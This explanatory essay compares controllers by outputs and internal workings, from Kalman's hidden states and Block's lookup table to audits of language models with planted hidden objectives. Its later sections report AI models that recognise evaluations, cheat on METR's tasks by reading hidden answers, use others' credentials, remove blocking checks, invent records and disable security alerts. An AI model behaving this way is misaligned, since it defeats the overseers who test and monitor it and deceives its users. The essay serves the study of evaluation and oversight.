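Wind-up eventually affects the valve, but some internal variables never affect any output, according to the equations that describe the system. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, worked out exactly how much an engineer can learn about a linear system by measuring it from outside. In a linear system, effects add up and doubling an input doubles its effect. Kalman showed that the internal variables of any such system can be sorted into four parts if the engineer first replaces them with suitable combinations.

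| | Outputs show it | Outputs don't show it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs can affect it | Measurement reveals this part | Hidden |
| Inputs can't affect it | Visible, but no input can move it | Hidden |

If engineers start the system from rest, apply any inputs they like and record every output, they can identify only the top left part. Kalman noted that Moore had already proved a counterpart for finite-state machines.

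The smallest example has two internal variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, an input *u*, and an output that shows only *x*₁. A prime means the rate of change per second:

*x*₁′ = −*x*₁ + *u*

*x*₂′ = *x*₂

The first variable, *x*₁, follows the input and fades when the input stops. The second, *x*₂, is unaffected by the input and has no effect on *x*₁. A box containing both variables would always give the same output as a box containing only *x*₁, whatever the input. But *x*₂ grows exponentially, reaching e^*t* times its starting value after *t* seconds. If it starts at 0.001, it reaches about 22 in 10 seconds.

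This growth is harmless in the equations but not in a real machine, which has to store the variable somewhere. Kalman's example is an analogue computer, which represents quantities as voltages, with a hidden part that is unstable. Electrical noise starts the hidden voltage growing, and nobody notices until it exceeds the computer's working range and the whole machine stops functioning. If *x*₂ were a voltage with a limit of 100, that would take about 11.5 seconds, and the output would be perfect until then. The Boeing 787's 248-day counter had a similar digital fault, as does a controller that writes every reading to a disk that nobody clears.

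Engineers can build such parts by accident. A linear system's transfer function is a formula that relates its output to its input, and each factor (*s* − *a*) in the denominator stands for a component that changes as e^(*at*). In one of Kalman's examples, the full formula is

(*s* − 2) / ((*s* + 1)(*s* − 2)(*s* + 3)) = 1 / ((*s* + 1)(*s* + 3))

Cancelling (*s* − 2) is correct algebra, but the component it removes from the formula, which grows as e^(2*t*), is still present in the machine. Kalman complained that some standard design methods relied on such cancellations without bringing the unwanted component under better control. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed similar oversights for inaccuracies in published stability analyses.

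Measuring only occasionally can hide more. Kalman showed that a system can lose controllability or observability when the sampling interval matches the period of its own oscillation. If the tank's valve swung between 45% and 55% exactly once a minute, a log with one reading a minute would show a steady valve, because every reading would fall at the same point in the swing. Readings taken every second would show the movement.

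### Braking when the brake light is on

A controller trained on recordings of people may take the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a well-known example in which a neural network learns to drive from camera images that show both the road and the dashboard. In the recordings, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. An identical network that can't see the dashboard has to learn when to brake from other cues, such as a pedestrian in the road.

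The faulty network could do very well in a replay test. Suppose an hour's recording has ten images a second, the driver brakes ten times for five seconds each, and the light in each image shows what the driver was doing one image earlier. The network starts and stops braking one image late each time, so it makes 20 mistakes in 36,000 images, an agreement of 99.94%. Scoring the braking images separately would expose a controller that never brakes, but it helps little with this network, which is right in 490 of the 500. If the network controlled the car, it would never brake, because the light is off when the car sets out and only braking would turn it on.

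The network never starts braking because the light, which depended on the driver's braking in the recordings, depends on the network's own braking on the road. This failure differs from the compounding of small errors.

De Haan and colleagues used the brake light as an illustration and ran their experiments on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, a simulated one-legged robot and three Atari video games. They trained pairs of otherwise identical networks on the same demonstrations. One network in each pair also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both networks predicted the actions in unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. When the networks were put in control, those with the extra information needed far more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the extra information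 predicted actions better than the other network but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a 2019 driving study by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who used the realistic streets of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one of the two networks received the car's past positions as input.

| | With the car's past path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
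| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The past path reveals the previous action, so causal confusion would produce this pattern. De Haan and colleagues call the pattern strong evidence of causal confusion, and add that a later study by Codevilla and colleagues confirmed it in realistic driving. The comparison is strong evidence that better prediction can go with worse driving, although the collision counts varied a great deal. Because nobody in the comparison checked which cue the network used, the evidence that causal confusion was the reason is weaker.

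To remedy this, they first train a single network to work with any subset of its cues by switching cues on and off at random during training. They then intervene to find the right subset, either by letting the network drive with different subsets and comparing its total scores, or by asking an expert what to do in the situations where the subsets disagree most. With 30 cues there are over a billion subsets, too many to try, so the method estimates from a sample how much each cue helps or harms.

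In the hill and robot tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number in the corner. Asking an expert failed in the video games. The method needs a description of the scene in which each variable stands for one thing, and its scores on the hill task dropped when the researchers deliberately mixed the variables. They tested the method only on tasks simpler than real driving.

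Later researchers tried to reduce trial and error. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on imitators that repeat the previous action, which it describes as a widespread form of the problem. Its method needs no trial runs during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a method that needs neither an expert nor a score. It only requires that engineers can choose the state in which each run starts, as they usually can in a laboratory. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a cue that the expert used, though it may leave some misleading cues in place. They demonstrated it on two simple control tasks.

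### Changing one cue at a time

De Haan and colleagues point out that turning the brake light on or off and watching the expert would show whether the light affects the expert's braking. Engineers can test a finished controller the same way, by replaying a recorded situation with only one cue changed and checking whether the output changes. This perturbation test requires control over the inputs but no access to the controller's workings.

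At 14:05 on an ordinary weekday, the tank level is 96 cm and the valve was last set to 60%. Three controllers all set it to 60%, each by a different rule. Controller A starts at 50% and adds 2.5 percentage points for every centimetre the level is below 100 cm. Controller B sets the valve to 50% in the morning and 60% from 14:04 onwards. Controller C repeats the last valve position.

| What the engineers change | Controller A | Controller B | Controller C |
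|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The level, to 100 cm | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| The clock, to 10:05 | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| The last valve position, to 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% |

Three altered replays distinguish between controllers whose outputs might match throughout a month of ordinary weekdays. The engineers also have to ask the operator, or someone else who knows the job, about the altered situations, because a change in output is a fault only if a competent person would have ignored the cue. An operator might sensibly consider the time as well as the level.

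When changing a cue doesn't change the output, the result is harder to interpret than when it does, because the controller may still use that cue. Suppose a fourth controller opens the valve to 60% if either the level is low or the clock has passed 14:04. At 14:05 with a low level, changing either cue alone leaves the valve at 60%, so the controller appears to use neither. The engineers would have to change both at once or start from a different situation. With 20 cues that can each take two values, there are 20 single changes and 190 pairs of changes, but more than a million combinations in all.

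The altered situation may also be unrealistic. Unless it is faulty, a car's brake light comes on only when someone is braking, and a neural network may react oddly to an image that breaks this rule simply because its training data contained none like it. Engineers can change only the cues they have thought of. If the controller had learned to recognise the second line by a faint ripple in the level signal, a test that altered the clock, the level and the valve position might not reveal this.

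### Block's lookup table

Except for Kalman's two boxes, all the controllers compared so far differ somewhere in their outputs. Philosophers have asked whether internal workings would matter if the outputs never differed. Ned Block gives the best-known argument that they would, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argues against the view that intelligence is simply the ability to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

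Block imagines a typed conversation that lasts an hour. Because a person can type only so much in that time, the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers writes down every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, and the machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds one that begins with all three sentences, and so on. The machine will respond sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

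He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His play is superb, but we can't judge his chess ability from it. Anyone who had praised his play would take the praise back on learning his method, even though the moves were the same.

The obvious objection to Block's example is that it would be too large to build. Block himself puts the number of conversations at 10¹⁵⁰⁰, on a rough assumption about how many sentences make sense, and that is far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the view he attacks is about what intelligence *is*, so an imaginary counterexample is enough. Some would add a condition that an intelligent system mustn't rely on a search that grows exponentially. Block answers that this gives up the original claim, because the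 condition is about the system's internal workings.

Ned Block does not require machines to think as people do. If Martians conversed with us as equals and turned out to process information quite differently, he would still call them intelligent. He rules out only one kind of inner working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that people often present his machine, nicknamed "Blockhead", as a knockdown objection to Turing's test.

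The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak from strong equivalence in a 1984 book, and his distinction can sort these cases. The lookup table and a thinking person would be weakly equivalent for an hour, because their inputs and outputs match, but not strongly equivalent, because their internal states differ. The tank controller with two states, Calm and Alert, could run on a chip or on a set of relays, and the two versions would be strongly equivalent. A table listing the right output for every possible hour of readings would be only weakly equivalent to both. With one reading a minute and two possible readings, that table would need to cover 2⁶⁰ sequences, or about a billion billion, while the two-state controller needs only four rows.

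### If the outputs always matched

A plant manager may consider differences in internal workings irrelevant. The tank doesn't need an intelligent controller, and replacing one controller with another that always gives the same outputs would make no difference to the tank's level.

The manager is right that a correct lookup table would keep the tank as safe as a correct rule, and Block's argument gives no reason to prefer the rule. But this claim depends on what counts as an input and an output. The inputs would have to include power cuts, heat, restarts and a full disk as well as level readings, because Kalman's two boxes agree for every value of *u* and one of them may still burn out. The outputs would have to include everything the controller does, such as sending the plant's production figures to its manufacturer.

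Internal workings also matter when people change the controller. Suppose the valve should now open after three low readings in a row instead of two. An engineer can make this change by adding one state to the two-state controller, but would have to correct an enormous number of entries in the lookup table. Two controllers that behave identically today may diverge after the same update, and a learned controller that has relied on a harmless cue for years may behave differently after more training.

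Moore's theorem implies that testing alone can't establish that the controller works the same way internally as the operator. The manager therefore needs to examine the controller's internal workings before using an argument that depends on this match.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

A controller's internal workings are easy to inspect when an engineer can read the program and find the integral. A large neural network has billions of numbers and no variable labelled "command" or "brake light". Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers do. Researchers have tested how much this research helps by planting a secret in a network and asking other people to find it.

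In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, and elsewhere published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes an exercise in finding a language model's hidden objective. One team trained the model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, and not to reveal this. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. They could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data, but they didn't all have the same access.

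Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, notes that they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed. Training data record how a model was developed, so the result is better evidence for inspecting a controller's development than for inspecting its network. Because only one team failed, we can't tell whether it failed from lack of access to the data, lack of skill, or bad luck.

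Human teams are also hard to reuse, because they can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic researchers therefore released a substitute model that anyone can investigate, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) followed with a larger set in *AuditBench*, planting 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. One version gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Another subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

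The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In every experiment it could chat with the model under investigation and use one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 investigations per tool, but these covered only 14 behaviours.

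| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts to write a user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's own reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the network's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the network, but they need more access than an ordinary user has, since a user normally can't make a chatbot continue raw text or put words at the start of its reply. A second language model generated the varied prompts. When the investigator had to come up with its own prompts, the three tools were no better than ordinary chat.

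Tools that examined or altered the network's internal activity helped with only some models. Researchers had trained half the models on documents that described the planted behaviour and half on examples of it. When models had received the gentler training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents and made almost no difference for those trained on examples. When models had received the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

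### Evidence that the investigator couldn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that an investigator could get a good clue from a tool and still not reach the right answer. When one model couldn't solve a programming problem, it cheated by writing code that only produced the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into patterns that people can often label, found a pattern related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

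The same tool, a sparse autoencoder, helped in another case. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder showed patterns related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers confirmed the suspicion. One of the tools that only varied the prompts did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 attempts.

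Altering the network can also produce false clues. When the researchers altered models to push them towards honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. An engineer who changes an internal number and sees the output change has learned what the altered controller does, but the unaltered controller may never reach that state.

Internal access may still be useful despite these results. The investigator was a fairly small model, and people or stronger models may use the clues better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. However, planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves, because the narrow training used to plant them can leave clear traces in the network. All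 the main results also come from one underlying model.

The ranking of the tools may not hold for a tank's valve controller. The best tools worked by getting a language model to produce text that revealed its training, but a valve controller outputs only valve positions. An engineer investigating the controller would have to rely more on training records, perturbation tests, and any internal values the supplier will share.

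## Displays that misreport and controllers that recognise a test

Anyone who judges a controller by watching it assumes that the display reports what is happening in the process and that the controller behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Both assumptions have failed in real systems, sometimes by accident and sometimes on purpose.

### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but stuck open when the pressure fell, and cooling water kept escaping. The control room had an indicator light for this valve. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the official inquiry, the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators believed the valve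 had closed, and the leak continued for over two hours.

The commission found that the same valve had stuck open a year before and that the plant had installed this light in response. A command is easy to display because the control system already has it, but displaying the valve's position requires a sensor on the valve.

Other instruments contradicted the light. BTW Media lists an unusually hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the reactor building, a filling sump and falling pressure in the cooling system. But more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the alarm printer fell more than an hour behind.

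The operators also misinterpreted the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. They had learned to keep this level steady and feared that the whole system was filling up, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by a local watchdog group, gives the water loss as about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes. That is an average of 320 gallons a minute, more than three times the reduced supply.

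The commission concluded that the reactor core would have avoided damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut the supply. It also criticised their training and the plant's emergency procedures, so the light was only one of several causes.

The tank's display could mislead in the same way. Suppose 60 litres a minute are flowing out, the operator sets the inlet valve to 60%, and it sticks at 50%. If the screen shows the setting instead of the position, it will show 60% while the level falls by 1 cm a minute. An operator could work out that these readings conflict, because a valve open at 60% would let in 60 litres a minute and hold the level steady, but couldn't tell from them whether the valve, the outflow meter or the level sensor is at fault.

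A log of settings can also distort the human reference. If the valve always opens 5 percentage points less than its setting, the operator will learn to set it to 65% to get 60%. If the plant then fits an accurate valve, a controller that copies the operator's old settings will let in 5 litres a minute too much. The tank will reach its upper alarm in 40 minutes unless the controller corrects for the rising level.

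### Normal readings during the attack on Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software aimed at the thousands of centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, found that it contained two different attacks. During the one that raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges, the operators' screens would have shown a 21-second recording of earlier sensor readings, repeated until the attack ended.

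The operators at Natanz would have seen plausible numbers and heard no alarm. The alarm software received the same recording as the screens, so the lack of an alarm would have seemed to confirm the readings. The plant's normal control program also kept running on the false values. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, people could in principle have noticed that their instruments disagreed.

Someone watching for five minutes would have seen about 14 repetitions, but few people would notice a repeating pattern in numbers that normally vary very little. A program could check for exact repetition, since small fluctuations in real sensor readings seldom repeat exactly.

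Many accounts of Stuxnet wrongly attribute the recording to the other attack, which changed the speed of the centrifuges. Langner explains that during that attack, any screen displaying the speed would have kept showing the last value from before it began. This would have looked right because the speed is normally constant. He thinks staff near the machines could have heard them slow down if they had taken off their protective headsets.

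Langner used the software and pictures of the plant, not the operators' own accounts, to work out what the operators would have seen. He cautions that nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. The best outside evidence of damage came from international inspectors, who counted centrifuges without relying on the plant's screens. From those counts, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

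Up to 10% of these centrifuges broke each year anyway, or about 870 of the 8,692 installed at the peak. The plant seems to have lost more than that within a few months. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not rule out poor manufacturing.

False readings can also make an operator and a replacement controller agree closely. Suppose the tank's level signal freezes at 100 cm during shadow running, and the outflow then drops from 50 to 40 litres a minute. The operator leaves the valve at 50%, and so would the controller. The engineers record perfect agreement while the level rises by 1 cm a minute. If the alarms use the same signal, the tank will overflow without setting them off.

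### A second measurement

The usual remedy is to measure the process in a way that doesn't depend on the display. The plant could fit the valve with a sensor that measures its actual position, and the tank with a second level gauge that has its own wiring and alarm. Someone could also read a gauge on the side of the tank once a shift.

A second gauge helps less if the same fault can affect both. Suppose each gauge is wrong in one hour out of 1,000. If their faults are independent, both will be wrong together in only one hour out of a million. But if the gauges share a power supply that fails in one hour out of 10,000 and freezes both readings, this failure alone will be a hundred times as common as two independent faults coinciding. To protect against deliberate interference, the second gauge must also be one that whoever tampered with the first can't reach.

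When two gauges disagree, the operator doesn't know which to believe. A third can show which is wrong if only one is faulty. The operator also has to notice the disagreement and know what to do about it, which was the difficulty at Three Mile Island. Engineers had temporarily installed an extra data recorder there during start-up and never removed it. It preserved a lot of information that investigators used afterwards, but it did not help the operators recognise the leak in time.

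Engineers should therefore record an independent measurement during any trial of a controller and compare it with the display, so that they can distinguish the controller's errors from errors in the information they or the controller received.

### Diesel cars that passed in the laboratory

A test with accurate instruments can still give misleading results if the controller behaves differently while being tested. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment on three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They measured nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, on five routes that included motorways, city streets and hills. A California laboratory also tested two of the cars on rollers, using an official driving cycle.

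| Car | On the road, compared with the legal limit | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | About 40% of the limit |
| C | Within the limit, except on the hilly route (about 10 times) | Not tested there |

On the road, car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much as it had in the laboratory. The researchers had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none. A cold engine usually emits more, but the road tests began with warm engines, so cold starts couldn't explain the excess. The equipment was probably not at fault either, because it measured car C's emissions as within the limit on most routes.

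These results did not prove that anyone had cheated. Emissions depend on how and where people drive, and car B met the limit on flat stretches of motorway at a steady speed. A badly designed emission control system might also have worked in the laboratory and failed on hills. Thompson and colleagues drew conclusions only about the three cars.

WVU Today (2015), the university's news service, identified cars A and B as Volkswagens. In September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of breaking the law. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars' software detected when an emissions test was under way and turned the full emission controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Yacobucci (2015) of the US Congressional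 Research Service reports that, according to the EPA, Volkswagen had admitted installing the software.

The case eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016. Car B's three laboratory runs agreed closely, which would normally make an engineer more confident in the result, but more tests of the same kind would have produced more passes. The rule of three wouldn't have helped, because a thousand laboratory passes are not a sample of ordinary driving.

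Measuring emissions on the road exposed the difference because the software had reduced the emission controls in ordinary driving. The laboratory results were also necessary, because high road emissions alone might have meant that the cars were dirty. It also helped that a car emits exhaust whenever its engine is running, so even one trip produces plenty of data.

A tank controller's missed alarms would be much harder to catch this way, because real alarms are rare. Engineers could instead look for differences in how the controller responds to frequent events, such as small changes in the level, but it might handle those normally and still fail to answer an alarm.

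### AI models that recognise an evaluation

Volkswagen's software detected tests because people had designed it to, but a language model can learn to recognise them without anyone intending it. AI developers call this ability evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats it as a problem for judging whether test results hold in real use.

OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen made the same kind of comparison as the university had with the cars. They tested whether six models respected warnings while working, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote in their reasoning that someone was evaluating them in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model. They also wrote this, wrongly,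 in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

If these statements count as judgements, the models' d′, a measure also used for how well human observers tell machines from people, was between 0.9 and 2.7. The true figure could be higher, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often tell evaluations from real use even when it didn't say so.

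*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard way to measure how well models recognise evaluations and how easy each evaluation is to recognise.

### What recognition changes

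A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave better in it, the way Volkswagen's cars did. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. A model trying to resist planted instructions might well ignore a genuine warning. But the researchers did not assign these guesses at random, so the easier cases may have made the purpose clearer. They also acknowledge that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

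An informal experiment found a change in the other direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when it was told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because the research took only a couple of days. It used a single environment and only one change to the prompt, chosen because it had been the most informative in an earlier experiment.

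Developers also report evidence that models recognise tests, often in system cards, which describe how a model was tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being evaluated. Anthropic also reported signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, but only modest effects on its behaviour.

Anthropic used tools to examine the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2's network. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema objects that the model's card gives little information about how the choices changed. Without this, a reader can't tell whether the audits made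 the model look safer or less safe than it is.

Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signs of evaluation awareness and see whether its behaviour changes. In a passage about Claude Opus 4.6 that Ivanov quotes, Anthropic reports that suppressing one such sign moderately increased misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not want. Random alterations to the network had much smaller effects, so disturbing the network probably doesn't explain the increase by itself. This is some evidence that the model had behaved better because it recognised the audit.

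*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which whether models said they were being tested had little bearing on what they did. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. OpenAI, however, believes that awareness of being tested has already influenced some alignment results, and points to work on its own o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

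The size and direction of the effect therefore seem to vary with the model and the test, so evaluators can't correct a score by a fixed amount. Scores for ability have the same problem. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a risk report in which Anthropic warns that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because it was told to or by its own choice.

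### A score of 11, 71 or 270 hours

A model can also get a good result by breaking the rules of the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, there are over 100 tasks, all in programming, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

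METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol accessed hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
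|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same recorded behaviour. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

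The equivalent for a replacement controller would be a trial scored only by minutes without an alarm. A controller that could change the alarm limits might get a perfect score by widening them, so the engineers would need to check what it had done as well as whether the alarm had sounded.

METR found it reassuring that the cheating was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported other misconduct, because this suggested that somebody would notice worse behaviour. But METR said a future model with far fewer visible problems could cause more concern, since it might have learned to avoid detection. If testers detect less cheating over time, they can't tell whether there is less of it or it is better hidden unless they know what share they detect. They could estimate this share by planting known examples of cheating in the records and counting how many the reviewers find.

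### More realistic tests and monitoring in use

One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. Anthropic has begun to base some scenarios on transcripts of real work inside the company and to back them with realistic computer systems. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a test that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even a simulation based on real conversations can fail if the simulated responses from software tools are inconsistent. Anthropic doesn't consider realism enough and intends to keep using other kinds of evidence.

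Monitoring during real use avoids the need to imitate it. OpenAI monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them, and it also uses a large amount of computing power to run auditing agents that search for faults. The audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish tasks, removed checks that blocked them, or invented records without telling the user. Reviewers have to examine the steps a model took, because someone who checked only whether a task was finished could have missed all of these.

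Outside assessors can check whether a developer's own tests are good enough. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week arrangement in which staff from Transluce, an AI research laboratory, would work at OpenAI and review how well its evaluations detect deception and similar behaviour. METR, another outside assessor, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

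Monitoring finds a fault only after it has occurred, so a process that can cause serious damage still needs limits such as the tank's guard. The monitoring can also stop working without anyone noticing, because people who receive no alerts may assume there are no faults. In one case at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and disabled security alerts.

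A tank controller that could silence its own alarms would create the same problem. The alarms should therefore reach people by a route that the controller can't change, and the alarm system should send a regular signal to show that it is still working.
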